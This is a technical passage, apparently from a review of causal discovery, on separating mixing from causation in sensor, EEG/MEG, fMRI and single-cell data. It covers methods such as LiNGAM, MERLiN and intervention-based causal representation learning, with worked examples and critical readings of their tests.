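They also tested it on 22 real time series, such as stock prices and river flows. They cut each series into short windows and treated the successive values as separate variables, without giving the algorithm their order. Causes come before effects, so they knew the correct order. LiNGAM found it in 5 cases and the reverse order in 9. It found no links in one case and gave inconsistent answers in the other 7. Some of the reversals are excusable, because the direction of time cannot be recovered from a random walk, which the IBM share price resembles. The researchers had also deliberately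 included data that might violate their assumptions. Still, these results give little reason to trust LiNGAM on data whose fit to the model is unknown.

LiNGAM may not detect that mixing violates the assumptions. On the leaking sensors, it would return the unmixed rival from the table, with the correct causal order and one false arrow from x₁ to x₃. This error is smaller than the one the conditional-independence method made in the previous section.

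Leaks in the other direction can do more damage. Suppose that y₃ leaks into the first sensor, so that x₁ = y₁ + 0.8y₃, and the other two sensors are clean. In terms of the sensors, the equations become

x₁ = 0.8x₃ + n₁
x₂ = x₁ − 0.8x₃ + n₂
x₃ = x₂ + n₃

These links form a loop, so no causal order fits them all. Suppose LiNGAM picks the order with the smallest sum of squared backward weights. The true order 1, 2, 3 scores 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28. The order 3, 1, 2 has only one backward link, from x₂ to x₃, and scores 1. LiNGAM therefore puts x₃, the last effect, first. An analyst who looked at the matrix before this step could notice the loop, but might just as reasonably attribute it to real feedback.

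Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. Hoyer, Shimizu and Kerminen allow hidden common causes in *Estimation of linear, non-gaussian causal models* (2006). In *Estimation of linear non-Gaussian acyclic models for latent factors*, Shimizu, Hoyer and Hyvärinen look for causal links among hidden factors instead of the measured variables. Models with hidden factors still need a restriction on the mixing, such as requiring the pure children described earlier.

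### Using time delays to separate mixing from causation

In brain recordings, mixing is practically instantaneous, while one area takes some time to influence another. If the sampling is fast enough, this difference can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose that causes act with a delay of one time step:

y(t) = By(t − 1) + n(t)
x(t) = Ay(t)

Substituting one equation into the other gives

x(t) = ABA⁻¹x(t − 1) + An(t)

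An analyst can predict each sensor from the previous readings and keep the prediction errors, An(t). These errors are a linear mixture of independent noise terms with mixing matrix A alone, so ICA on the errors recovers A up to the order and scale of its columns. Applying A⁻¹ to the original recordings then gives the causal variables, and the prediction weights ABA⁻¹ give the links between them.

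The leaking example shows why this works. If each link in the chain takes one time step, the prediction errors of the three sensors are n₁, n₂ and n₁ + n₃. The leak makes n₁ appear in two sensors at the same instant, while the link from y₂ to y₃ only lets us predict the third sensor from the second one's past.

An earlier method, MVARICA, follows these two steps. *Modeling sparse connectivity between underlying brain sources for EEG/MEG* (Haufe, Tomioka and colleagues, 2009) introduces Sparsely-Connected Sources Analysis (SCSA), which instead estimates the unmixing and the delayed links together. This makes it possible to add a penalty that removes weak links between sources. The same penalty would make little sense in MVARICA's first step, because even a few links between sources produce many apparent links between sensors.

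The tests of SCSA used simulated EEG with seven sources, seven of the 42 possible links between them, and a realistic model of how signals spread to 118 electrodes. Each of the seven noise conditions had 100 datasets. SCSA typically recovered the mixing matrix with the smallest error, followed by SCSA without the penalty, CICAAR, MVARICA and ordinary ICA. Small errors in the unmixing could still cause large errors in the estimated links.

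This test favoured SCSA because the simulated noise had exactly the distribution that the method assumes, and all causal effects were linear and delayed. The results show that joint estimation helps when the model's assumptions hold, but the test used no real recordings, so it can't show how often they hold in the brain.

The approach also fails if causes act faster than the sampling. The prediction errors then contain effects from within one time step, and ICA again recovers only a product of mixing and causation. Zhu, Parkkonen and Hyvärinen (2025), in *Second-order instantaneous causal analysis of spontaneous MEG*, point out that this is a problem for slow signals such as functional MRI (fMRI) or the changing strength of brain rhythms, because an influence crosses the brain before the next measurement.

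### Causal links between the strengths of sources

Another approach is to assume that the sources influence the strength of one another's fluctuations, but not the signals themselves. The signals can then remain uncorrelated, so a method based on correlations can separate them. *Source Separation and Higher-Order Causal Analysis of MEG and EEG* (Zhang and Hyvärinen, 2012) develops such a model for EEG and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic field outside the head.

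In their model, each source partly follows its own past, and the rest is an unpredictable part eᵢ. The variance of that part changes over time:

σᵢ²(t) = ωᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ eⱼ²(t − 1) + βᵢσᵢ²(t − 1)

A nonzero αᵢⱼ means that a large fluctuation in source j changes the expected size of the next fluctuation in source i. Economists use similar equations for financial markets, where volatile days tend to follow one another. The method first separates the sources, using differences in their autocorrelations (how each relates to its own past values) and in how their variances change, and then estimates the links between the variances.

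In simulations with ten sources, 4,000 samples and 40 repetitions, the proposed separation methods were among the best, and FastICA did worse than most. But the sources had Gaussian noise, and only four had a changing variance that made them non-Gaussian overall. FastICA could not have separated the other six, which were Gaussian, so the comparison shows the value of using time structure but gives little evidence of how well FastICA works on suitable data.

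Zhang and Hyvärinen then analysed about 12 minutes of MEG recordings from one volunteer, who received sounds, images and touches. They reduced 204 channels to 40 components and selected 17 that looked like brain activity. The estimated links divided these into two groups, one mainly related to vision and the other to touch and movement. Influences were positive within the groups and mostly negative between them. Two sources that linked the groups also lay between them in the brain. The result is plausible, but the researchers chose the components by eye and drew the line between the groups by hand, and nobody knows the true links.

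Zhu and colleagues studied a much larger group, 610 people at rest. They used 15 sources from a nonlinear version of ICA and measured each one's energy once per second. To decide whether source a causes source b, they predicted b from a and a from b, and chose the direction in which the prediction error was closer to independent of the predictor. The method takes the autocorrelation of the signals into account, so it can work even for Gaussian data. It fails if the cause and the noise have the same autocorrelation, which they confirmed in a simulation.

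There was no true graph to compare against, so one test was whether the two halves of each person's recording gave similar results. The causal measures had an average correlation of 0.71 between halves, compared with 0.65 for Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps predict another, and 0.61 for a pairwise version of LiNGAM. The estimated networks also predicted people's ages better, with an average error of 11.3 years, compared with 12.5 and 13.6 for the other two methods.

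Both comparisons are useful, but neither shows that the arrows are right. Any mixing left after the separation would probably affect both halves of a recording in the same way, so the false links it produced would look consistent. The age prediction shows that the networks contain information about age, but networks with wrong arrows could contain it too.

### Signs that the separation has failed

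One warning sign is dependence between the components, which can be detected by checking whether their squares or strengths are correlated. Correlations between the components themselves are not a useful check, because whitening and rotation force them to 0 even when the rotation is wrong. In the two-source example, z₁ and z₂ are uncorrelated mixtures, but their squares always add up to 2, so when one is large in magnitude, the other is small.

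Zhang and Hyvärinen found that the strengths of the sources they separated from MEG data were dependent, which they regard as a challenge to using ICA for brain activity. The rotation may still be correct, however. Real sources may rise and fall together, for instance when a person becomes more alert, and then no rotation would make them fully independent.

Components can also pass the check without being the causal variables, as ICA's perfectly independent components do in the leaking example.

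Another warning sign is that the components change between runs of the algorithm. FastICA starts from a random direction and can stop at a local optimum. Shimizu and colleagues observe that ICA algorithms are usually fairly stable when the data fit the model and unstable when they do not. They therefore ran LiNGAM 100 times for each setting in their time-series test, and found the 7 inconsistent cases that way. Resampling the data is a stricter test because it also shows whether the result depends on a few unusual samples or people.

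*Sample Dependence-Aware Blind Source Separation for Linear Causal Discovery* (Kumbasar, Kumbasar and Adali, 2026) used resampling to compare four ways of estimating LiNGAM's causal links. FastICA and *DirectLiNGAM* (Shimizu, Inazumi and colleagues, 2011), which estimates the model without ICA, use only non-Gaussianity. WASOBI uses only dependence over time, and ERBM uses both.

In simulations with 20 variables, ERBM was the only method that worked well for every type of noise, although it sometimes needed more data than the specialised methods. With Gaussian noise that depended on its own past, WASOBI was nearly perfect at about 2,000 samples, while ERBM needed about 10,000.

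The researchers then applied the methods to fMRI data from 250 healthy people, looking for causal links among seven brain networks. They resampled the participants 500 times and measured how consistently each method ordered every pair of networks, on a scale from 0 to 1. ERBM scored 0.73, WASOBI 0.57, DirectLiNGAM 0.45 and FastICA 0.42. But the two most stable methods contradicted each other on one pair of networks. ERBM made the first an ancestor of the second in 79% of resamples, while WASOBI gave the opposite order in 86%.

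## Searching a mixture for the effect of a known cause

An experimenter who knows one causal variable in a mixture, and can influence it at random, may not need to recover all the others. MERLiN (Mixture Effect Recovery in Linear Networks) searches the mixture for a single effect of the known variable. It allows the sources to depend on one another, but relies on a strong assumption about how they mix, which brain recordings probably violate.

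### How two dependences identify an effect

Weichwald and colleagues start from three inputs:

- S, a variable that the experimenter randomises, such as an instruction at the start of each trial
- x, the recordings, a linear mixture x = Ay of the causal variables
- v, a set of weights that extracts one causal variable that S affects, so that y₁ = vᵀx

The aim is to find weights w for which Y = wᵀx is an effect of y₁, up to scale. MERLiN looks for a Y with two properties:

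(a) Y depends on y₁.
(b) Y is independent of S given y₁.

If Y is a causal variable and faithfulness holds, these properties imply S → y₁ → Y, where each arrow may pass through other variables. The proof works by elimination:

1. By (a), either y₁ causes Y, or Y causes y₁, or some third variable h causes both.
2. Suppose that y₁ does not cause Y, but Y causes y₁. Then S and Y are both causes of y₁, which makes them dependent given y₁. For example, if y₁ is high although S was low, Y was probably high. This contradicts (b).
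3. Suppose instead that only h connects them. Then S and h are both causes of y₁, so they are dependent given y₁. Since h affects Y, S and Y are dependent too, which again contradicts (b).
4. Therefore y₁ causes Y. If S also reached Y by a route that avoids y₁, S and Y would remain dependent given y₁, so (b) excludes that as well.

Randomising S guarantees that nothing in the brain affects it. Step 3 holds even if nobody has measured h, so a hidden common cause cannot create a false effect. But if y₁ affects Y and h affects both, property (b) fails and MERLiN misses a real effect because it cannot find Y.

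*Identification of causal relations in neuroimaging data with latent confounders* (Grosse-Wentrup, Janzing and colleagues, 2015) proves a nearly identical theorem for variables that are already separated. It relates the theorem to instrumental variables, which economists use to study a cause they cannot manipulate. An instrument affects the outcome only through the supposed cause, and the theorem's conditions test whether S is an instrument.

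### The objective

With linear effects and Gaussian noise, property (b) corresponds to a zero in a precision matrix. Let P be the precision matrix of S, y₁ and wᵀx, in that order. MERLiN chooses w to maximise

f(w) = |P₂₃| − |P₁₃|

The first term measures the link between y₁ and Y given S, and the second measures the link between S and Y given y₁. The weights must have length 1, because otherwise shrinking Y would raise the score.

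Take a small example in which S and all the noise terms have variance 1:

y₁ = S + n₁
y₂ = y₁ + n₂
y₃ = n₃

For Y = y₂, the sum of squares is S² + (y₁ − S)² + (y₂ − y₁)². This gives P₂₃ = −1 and P₁₃ = 0, so the true effect scores 1.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute y₁ = vᵀx for every trial, and from then on consider only weights perpendicular to v.
2. Start from random weights w of length 1.
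3. Estimate P from the trials and calculate f(w).
4. Move w in the direction that raises f fastest, keep its length at 1, and repeat until the score stops improving.

The basic version needs at least as many trials as recorded variables.

### The false solution and orthogonal mixing

Without the restriction in step 1, MERLiN could return y₁ + y₃, even though y₃ is unrelated to every other variable. The sum has both properties because it depends on y₁ and, given y₁, is independent of S, since only y₃ still varies. The proof does not apply, because y₁ + y₃ is not a causal variable. Rescaled to length 1, the sum scores 1.41, more than the true effect, and the score grows without limit as the amount of y₃ shrinks.

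Weichwald and colleagues exclude this solution by assuming that A is an orthogonal matrix, which is a square matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1. The inverse of an orthogonal matrix is its transpose, so the weights v that extract y₁ are also the first column of A. The coefficient of y₁ in wᵀx is the dot product of w with that column, wᵀv, which is 0 if w is perpendicular to v.

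If the mixing is not orthogonal, some of y₁ can remain. Suppose that x₁ = y₁, x₂ = y₂ and x₃ = y₃ + y₁. The weights v = (1, 0, 0) extract y₁ perfectly, but the perpendicular weights (0, 0, 1) extract x₃, which is the false solution. Both x₃ and the true effect x₂ score 1, but an equal mixture of them scores 1.41, so MERLiN would return the mixture.

Some extra assumption seems unavoidable. Xu, Parkkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures*, note that no existing model recovers arbitrarily dependent components from arbitrary linear mixtures without further structure. Orthogonality is one such assumption, but it describes EEG poorly because neighbouring brain sources reach many of the same electrodes with similar weights.

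Whitening the recordings first, as ICA does, makes the mixing orthogonal only if the causal variables are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A cause and its effect are normally correlated, so whitening fails in the case that MERLiN addresses. It also prevents MERLiN from finding a linear effect of y₁. After whitening, perpendicular weights give uncorrelated signals, so every signal left in the search is uncorrelated with y₁.

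### Combinations that outscore the effect

Even when the mixing is orthogonal, a mixture of variables can score higher than any single causal variable. Weichwald and colleagues expect the objective to suppress unrelated variables because these act as noise. This happens in the small example, where y₂ + y₃ scores only 0.71 after rescaling. But if n₂ has variance 4, y₂ scores 0.25, while a suitable mixture of y₂ and y₃ scores 0.29. The error arises because entries of a precision matrix depend on the scale of the variables. Using partial correlations instead would correct it, since they do not depend on scale.

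Other combinations are harder to exclude. If y₁ has two equally noisy effects, their average depends on y₁ more strongly than either one does, so MERLiN scores the average higher. Subtracting an effect's other causes also raises the score. If y₂ = y₁ + y₃ + n₂, then y₂ alone scores 0.5, while y₂ − y₃ scores 1.41 after rescaling, because the subtraction removes a source of noise. MERLiN therefore recovers a cleaner signal of y₁'s influence instead of y₂ itself.

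In *Recovery of non-linear cause-effect relationships from linearly mixed neuroimaging data*, Weichwald, Gretton and colleagues (2016) suggest trying to separate several effects by removing the first direction found and running the algorithm again. With two equal effects, however, the first run finds their sum. Removing this sum leaves only their difference, in which y₁ cancels out, so the second run finds nothing.

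### Simulations

Weichwald and colleagues tested MERLiN on 100 simulated datasets for each setting, using random orthogonal mixing matrices. Apart from constants, the equations were

y₁ = S + bh + n₁
y₂ = y₁ + an₂
y₃ = S + n₃
y₄ = bh + n₄

The remaining variables were pure noise. The correct answer was y₂. The parameter a set how noisy y₂ was, and b set the strength of h, a hidden common cause of y₁ and y₄.

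Changing the value of b made little difference, because y₄ depends on S given y₁ and so doesn't have property (b). MERLiN did worse when y₂ was noisier or there were more variables, and better when there were more samples. With 300 samples, it did well with 100 variables if the noise was low (a = 0.1), and with 5 variables if the noise was moderate (a = 1).

In higher dimensions the recovered weights were often far from the correct ones, though still much closer than random weights usually are. Random weights are an easy baseline to beat, because in 100 dimensions nearly every random direction is almost perpendicular to the correct one.

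All the simulations used orthogonal mixing, and in none of them did h affect both y₁ and y₂, which would have hidden the effect. The simulated graph also contains a false solution that orthogonal mixing does not exclude. With b = 1, the expected value of y₄ given S and y₁ is (y₁ − S)/2, apart from constants, and that of y₃ is S. The expected value of y₃ + 2y₄ is therefore y₁, whatever the value of S. This combination has both properties, although y₁ affects neither y₃ nor y₄. It scores 0.32 after rescaling, so y₂ scores higher at moderate noise. But if y₁ had no effects, MERLiN could still return a combination like this one.

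### Imaginary coherency as a guard against leakage

EEG researchers often study the power of a brain rhythm rather than the raw voltage. The power of a weighted sum is not the weighted sum of the powers, so the EEG version of MERLiN combines the electrode signals before calculating power. For each candidate w, it calculates the logarithm of the combined signal's power in each trial and computes the precision matrix from these values.

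This version also uses imaginary coherency to guard against volume conduction. A Fourier transform represents a signal at a given frequency by a complex number, whose size is the amplitude and whose angle is the phase. For two signals with coefficients p and q, the coherency is

E[pq*] / √(E[pp*] E[qq*])

where * reverses the sign of the phase. Suppose that p leaks into the second recording, which becomes q + p, and that p and q are independent. The numerator is then E[pp*], which is a real number, so the imaginary part is 0. If one signal follows the other with phase lag φ, the imaginary part is proportional to sin φ.

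Nolte and Müller explain in *Localizing and estimating causal relations of interacting brain rhythms* that this holds for any number of non-interacting sources and any pattern of spread. MERLiN multiplies |P₂₃| by the size of the imaginary coherency, summed over the frequency band. This also penalises the false solution y₁ + y₃, since its coherency with y₁ is real. The penalty is imperfect because estimates of the imaginary coherency from a finite recording are never exactly 0, and a very strong dependence can outweigh a small multiplier.

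The guard may also reject real effects. In *Zero-phase-delay synchrony between interacting neural populations*, Mehra, Beyh and colleagues (2025) used EEG from 153 people to compare pairs of brain regions far enough apart for leakage to be negligible. Most of the connectivity still had a phase lag at or near zero. At 0.3 radians, the largest lag they count as near zero, imaginary coherency understates a connection by 70%.

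Imaginary coherence also leaves some false links. If a source that truly lags behind y₁ leaks into a third signal, that signal will appear to lag behind y₁ too. *Adaptive cortical parcellations for source reconstructed EEG/MEG connectomes* found that, in realistic simulations, imaginary coherence produced fewer false links than ordinary coherence but missed more real ones.

### The neurofeedback test

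Weichwald and colleagues used recordings from an experiment in which three people learned to control the power of fast oscillations (55–85 Hz) in the right superior parietal cortex, towards the back of the head. A ball on a screen showed them this power. Each person did two sessions of 60 one-minute trials, and in each trial was told to move the ball up or down. The instruction was S, and the parietal power was y₁. The weights v came from a beamformer, a filter that passes signals from one brain location and suppresses others.

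Earlier brain-stimulation studies suggested that the parietal region would affect the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues had already tested this by estimating activity at 15,028 locations and checking each separately. They found apparent effects of the parietal region at 31.1% of the locations, including the expected one. When they reversed the roles of the two signals, only 0.06% passed. Leakage could also produce this contrast, because a location whose estimated activity is y₁ plus unrelated noise passes the forward test, as the false solution does, and fails the reversed one.

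MERLiN searched the electrode signals directly, using 33 of the 121 electrodes because there were so few trials. The medial prefrontal cortex appeared in five of the six sessions and in the group average. Different random starting points gave consistent results within each session. Unlike the earlier search, MERLiN did not find a second target, the anterior middle frontal gyrus, perhaps because it returns only one combination of effects. The absolute correlations were:

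| Session (person, recording) | y₁ and Y | S and y₁ | S and Y | S and Y given y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1R1 | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| S1R2 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| S2R1 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| S2R2 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| S3R1 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| S3R2 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

In the outlier, S3R2, the recovered signal correlates at 0.95 with y₁. Weichwald and colleagues suggest that MERLiN essentially found the parietal signal again, because the mixing was not orthogonal and step 1 only weakened that signal. The partial correlation of 0.67 shows that Y also contains information about the instruction that y₁ lacks. Y may measure the parietal response better than the beamformer does. In any case, property (b) fails, so this session does not support S → y₁ → Y.

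The other sessions are not all convincing. In S3R1, the correlation was 0.90 and the partial correlation was 0.02, but y₁ plus unrelated noise would also produce these values. The better evidence for a real effect is that the recovered activity was in the predicted region, far from the parietal cortex.

### Nonlinear effects

The linear objective can miss a curved relation between y₁ and its effect, or a nonlinear dependence on S. The 2016 extension replaces both terms with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect dependence of any shape. The extension fits a flexible curve that predicts Y from y₁, then subtracts the prediction from Y. If the remainder is independent of S and y₁ together, then Y is independent of S given y₁. The algorithm therefore searches for a Y that depends strongly on y₁ but whose remainder depends little on S or y₁. To limit overfitting, it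 fits the curve on two thirds of the trials and calculates the remainder on the other third, rotating through all three parts.

The nonlinear version gave much the same results as the linear one on the same six sessions. Weichwald and colleagues conclude that linear methods are enough for relations within one EEG frequency band. But with 60 trials per session, they could easily have missed a moderately nonlinear relation.

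### Why ordinary significance tests fail

A standard test of the correlation between y₁ and Y assumes that the researcher chose Y before looking at the data. MERLiN instead uses the data to choose a Y with a high correlation with y₁ and a low partial correlation with S. With 33 electrodes and 60 trials, it can find a combination that meets these criteria by chance, so the low partial correlations in the table are weaker evidence than they seem.

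Weichwald and colleagues propose shuffling the data many times and rerunning the whole optimisation after each shuffle to see how often chance alone gives an equally high score. Another option is to choose w on some trials and test it on others, although 60 trials are few to split. Neither approach fully solves the problem with property (b), which requires evidence that a dependence is absent. A test may miss a dependence because there is too little data. Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues had the same problem and could not give a p-value for their conclusion, so they used simulations to estimate how often their procedure would be wrong.

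### What MERLiN would need in a neural network

No published study appears to have applied MERLiN to the activations of a neural network. In such a study, S could be a property of the prompt that researchers set at random, such as whether a customer's message is polite or rude. The recordings x would be the activations at one layer, and v would be a direction trusted to represent a known feature, such as hostility. MERLiN would search for a feature that hostility affects.

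Randomising the prompt is easy, but the known feature must come from an earlier layer, because features in the same layer cannot affect each other there. The code that Weichwald, Grosse-Wentrup and Gretton released allows this, since it accepts measured values of y₁ in place of v. But many language models add each layer's output to its input, so the later activation probably still contains y₁. Researchers could not remove y₁ without a direction v in the later layer, and the search could again return y₁ + y₃. The prompt property must also affect the target only through y₁, but rudeness probably changes many features at once.

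Researchers often find a feature's direction with a linear probe, a simple model trained to predict a property from the activation. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that probes can succeed even on random features. In their simulation, a probe recovered two hidden variables almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 units wide. Yet in wide untrained networks, those variables linearly explained only about 20% of the variance in the activations. An accurate probe can therefore supply good values of y₁, but its accuracy alone doesn't establish that removing the probe's direction would remove y₁. That conclusion would follow if the mixing were orthogonal, but superposition rules out orthogonal mixing.

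Some training methods might produce orthogonal mixing. *DSReg* cites a proof that one self-supervised method recovers Gaussian hidden variables up to an orthogonal transformation. But that method trains the network's outputs to be uncorrelated with equal variance. If it succeeds, the hidden variables are uncorrelated too, so the problem with whitening applies here too.

Researchers can also intervene on a network directly and, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes, rapidly. Causal mediation analysis, which *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) surveys, uses such interventions to test whether an internal variable transmits an input's effect to the output. To look for effects of y₁, researchers could set it to two values and compare the later activations. They would still need to know which direction to change, and the comparison would show the combined change in all the affected features.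 But this method would not require faithfulness or orthogonal mixing in the later layer.

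## Recovering causal variables from interventions and several environments

Comparing several datasets recorded through the same sensors can separate mixing from causation, which is generally impossible with one dataset. The mixing stays the same, so if only one causal mechanism changes between two datasets, the difference between the recordings comes from that change. One suitable change for each hidden variable is enough to recover all the variables and the causal arrows between them.

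### What a single change reveals

Take the leaking sensors again, which record y₁, y₂ and y₃ + y₁. Their precision matrix comes from a sum with one square for each noise term:

x₁² + (x₂ − x₁)² + (x₃ − x₁ − x₂)²

Its rows are (3, 0, −1), (0, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Call this the reference dataset.

In dataset 1, the variance of n₁ falls from 1 to 1/4. Each square is divided by the variance of its noise term, so x₁² becomes 4x₁². The top-left entry of the precision matrix rises from 3 to 6 and no other entry changes. The difference between the two matrices therefore has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row, here (1, 0, 0). The entries of this row are the weights that extract y₁ from the sensors, and the leak into the third sensor does not change them.

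In dataset 2, y₁ no longer influences y₂, but n₂ keeps its variance. The square (x₂ − x₁)² becomes x₂², and the difference between the precision matrices has rows (−1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Its rank is two because the old square contains y₂ − y₁ and the new one contains only y₂. The rows are still useful because every combination of them extracts a mixture of y₁ and y₂ with no y₃.

Squires and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, an intervention on one hidden variable changes the precision matrix by a matrix of rank one if the variable has no causes and rank two if it has some.

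The rule fails when an intervention changes only the noise variance of a variable with causes. Suppose dataset 2 had only reduced the variance of n₂ to 1/4 and left the link from y₁ intact. The difference would then be 3(x₂ − x₁)², which has rank one, and an analyst would mistake x₂ − x₁ for a variable without causes. If every dataset changed only a noise variance, the analyst would recover n₁, n₂ and n₃ with no arrows between them, as ICA does. Squires and colleagues therefore require an intervention on a variable with causes to change more than its noise variance.

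### From ranks to variables

A hard intervention removes the influence of all of a variable's direct causes, though the variable may still vary at random. Dataset 2 contains such an intervention on y₂. Let dataset 3 contain one on y₃, so that y₃ = n₃ and the last square becomes (x₃ − x₁)². Dataset 1 also counts as containing a hard intervention, on y₁, because y₁ has no causes to remove.

Squires and colleagues' algorithm does not know which variable each intervention affects. On these datasets it works roughly as follows:

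1. Subtract the reference precision matrix from each of the others and look for a difference of rank one. Only dataset 1 has one, which gives the direction (1, 0, 0).
2. Remove this direction from the rows of the remaining differences and look again. Dataset 2 now has rank one, with direction (0, 1, 0), while dataset 3 still has rank two. Removing both directions leaves (0, 0, 1) for dataset 3.
3. Find each variable's ancestors by putting the removed directions back one at a time. For dataset 3, putting back (0, 1, 0) raises the rank to two, so y₂ is an ancestor of y₃. The same test on dataset 2 makes y₁ an ancestor of y₂, and therefore of y₃.
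4. Use the causal order to split each precision matrix into its squares, starting with the last variable. The only square that differs between the reference and dataset 3 has become (x₃ − x₁)². The intervention was hard, so this square contains y₃ and none of its causes. Hence y₃ = x₃ − x₁, up to scale.

By the end of step 3, the algorithm has found the causal order, but its directions are still the three raw sensors, and the third still contains the leak. Step 4 uses the causal order to remove the leak. The precision matrix of the recovered variables then has a zero in the entry for y₁ and y₃, as it should for the chain.

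The algorithm uses only variances and covariances, so it works for Gaussian data, where ICA fails. It also needs few labels. If the sensors are free of noise, the rank of any precision matrix equals the number of hidden variables. Two hard interventions on the same variable normally give precision matrices that differ by rank one, which identifies duplicates. After removing the duplicates, the algorithm subtracts each dataset's precision matrix from each of the others and adds up the ranks of the differences. The dataset with the smallest total is the reference.

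### When an intervention is missing

Squires and colleagues prove that a reference dataset and one hard intervention on each hidden variable are enough to determine the graph, and the variables up to order and scale. They also prove that fewer interventions are not enough in the worst case.

The leaking sensors example shows why. Without dataset 3, the square (x₃ − x₁ − x₂)² is the same in every dataset. The third hidden variable could then be x₃, x₃ − x₁ or x₃ − x₁ − x₂, with two, one or no direct causes respectively. Further interventions on y₁ and y₂ would not show which of these is correct.

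The graph can sometimes be found with fewer interventions than the worst case requires. With two hidden variables and an intervention only on the effect, the rank of two is enough to determine the direction of the arrow, although preliminary computations by Squires and colleagues suggest that the mixing weights remain undetermined. In the worst case, finding the graph requires d − 1 interventions when the sensors measure the d causal variables directly, and d when they measure an unknown mixture of them.

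### Simulated and single-cell data

Squires and colleagues simulated 500 random models at each sample size, with five hidden variables and ten sensors. As the sample size grew from 2,500 to 250,000, the errors in the mixing and the causal weights shrank, and the algorithm more often matched every intervention to the right variable. The simulated interventions were strong, since each removed all of a variable's causes and raised its noise variance from a value between 2 and 4 to one between 6 and 8.

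They then used data on gene activity in 90,000 cells from a lung cancer cell line, in which experimenters had overexpressed 83 mutant versions of the cancer gene KRAS. They fitted their model to ten mutations and 100 genes, set the smallest weights to zero, and generated new data from the resulting model so that they could test the algorithm against a known answer. The algorithm recovered this model, but from datasets of 1 million to 100 million samples, far more than the number of real cells.

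An exploratory analysis used all 83 mutations and 83 genes. Several mutations at G12 and G13, two positions in the KRAS protein where mutations are known to drive cancer, affected hidden variables with many descendants. Five of the hidden variables were associated with survival in a separate group of 589 lung cancer patients, at a lenient significance level of 0.1.

These findings are weak evidence that the hidden variables are real. The experiment provides an average of only about 1,100 cells per mutation to estimate a precision matrix with 3,486 distinct entries. The algorithm also assigns every mutation its own hidden variable, although many mutations of a single gene could plausibly act on the same process. Squires and colleagues say the output should be treated as exploratory.

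### Soft interventions

A soft intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes but may not remove the dependence. Many real interventions only weaken it. Suppose dataset 3 only halves the link from y₂ to y₃. The last square becomes (x₃ − x₁ − ½x₂)², which still contains a cause of y₃, so step 4 no longer works. The third variable could be x₃ − x₁, with one cause whose influence has halved, or x₃, with a second cause, y₁, whose influence has stayed the same.

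Steps 1 to 3 still work, so soft interventions recover the variables up to ancestors. Squires and colleagues prove that no method can do better in linear models with one soft intervention per variable.

Even a variable's ancestors can be identified incorrectly if the interventions only shift averages. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (Zhang, Squires and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two variables, where u₁ is standard Gaussian and u₂ = u₁ + n. One experiment raises the average of u₁ by 1. This also raises the average of u₂ by 1, so u₂ − u₁ does not change. Another experiment raises the average of u₂ by 1 without changing u₁, so the average of u₂ − u₁ also rises by 1.

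An analyst who sees only mixtures could conclude that u₂ − u₁ is the cause and u₂ is its effect. On this account, the first experiment acts on the effect, because the supposed cause stays the same. The second acts on the cause, and the effect changes with it. This account fits the data perfectly, even though it reverses the arrow between the targets of the two experiments.

Zhang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming linear interventional faithfulness. Roughly, if a variable is the target of an intervention or is directly caused by the target, adding multiples of variables that are not downstream of the target can't cancel the intervention's effect on it. Under this assumption, one soft intervention per variable is enough to recover the variables up to ancestors, even if the mixing is polynomial. But Varici and colleagues point out that the assumption implies nonlinear causal mechanisms.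 In a linear model, subtracting the right multiple of the cause always cancels its effect, as u₂ − u₁ does.

### Comparing scores instead of precision matrices

Varici and colleagues extend the rank argument to nonlinear mechanisms by using the score, the gradient of the log density. For Gaussian data with mean 0 and precision matrix Θ, the score at a point x is −Θx, so comparing precision matrices is a special case of comparing scores. An intervention changes the score of the hidden variables only in the entries for the target and its direct causes.

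In a linear Gaussian model, this change never spans more than two directions, however many causes the target has. If the mechanisms are sufficiently nonlinear, it spans one direction for the target and one for each direct cause. Soft interventions then reveal each variable's direct causes, which together give the whole graph. Each recovered variable may still be mixed with its *surrounding parents*, the direct causes that also directly cause everything it directly causes. In the chain, y₁ and y₂ are recovered with no other variable mixed in, but y₃ may contain some y₂.

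Their algorithm, LSCALE-I, can also use hard interventions, and then it recovers the variables up to order and scale for almost any causal model. In dataset 3, y₃ is independent of y₁ and y₂, so the last step isolates y₃ by subtracting the part of x₃ that x₁ and x₂ predict in that dataset. This part equals x₁, so subtracting it from x₃ leaves y₃.

Varici and colleagues tested LSCALE-I on random graphs with five hidden variables. With linear mechanisms and hard interventions, the recovered variables had an average correlation of 1.00 with the true ones. The recovered graphs had an average of about 1.6 wrong arrows with 5,000 samples per dataset and 0.1 to 0.2 with 50,000. Recording 100 sensors instead of 5 made little difference.

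The results for soft interventions and quadratic mechanisms were much worse. The algorithm made about 0.1 errors per graph when it received the exact scores, but about 6 when it had to estimate them from 50,000 samples per dataset. The random graphs had 5 arrows on average, so a method that drew no arrows would have made about 5 errors. The theorem for this case is correct, but score estimation is not yet accurate enough to make it useful.

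### Changing several variables at once

Most of these theorems assume that a single hidden variable changes in each dataset. This is hard to arrange because nobody knows what the hidden variables are until the method has found them.

*Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* shows that interventions on several variables can work if they hold the variables at constant values. Suppose that one dataset fixes y₁ and y₂, another fixes y₁ and y₃, and a third fixes y₂ and y₃. With the leaking sensors, these combinations become constant:

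- y₁ and y₂ fixed: x₁ and x₂
- y₁ and y₃ fixed: x₁ and x₃
- y₂ and y₃ fixed: x₂ and x₃ − x₁

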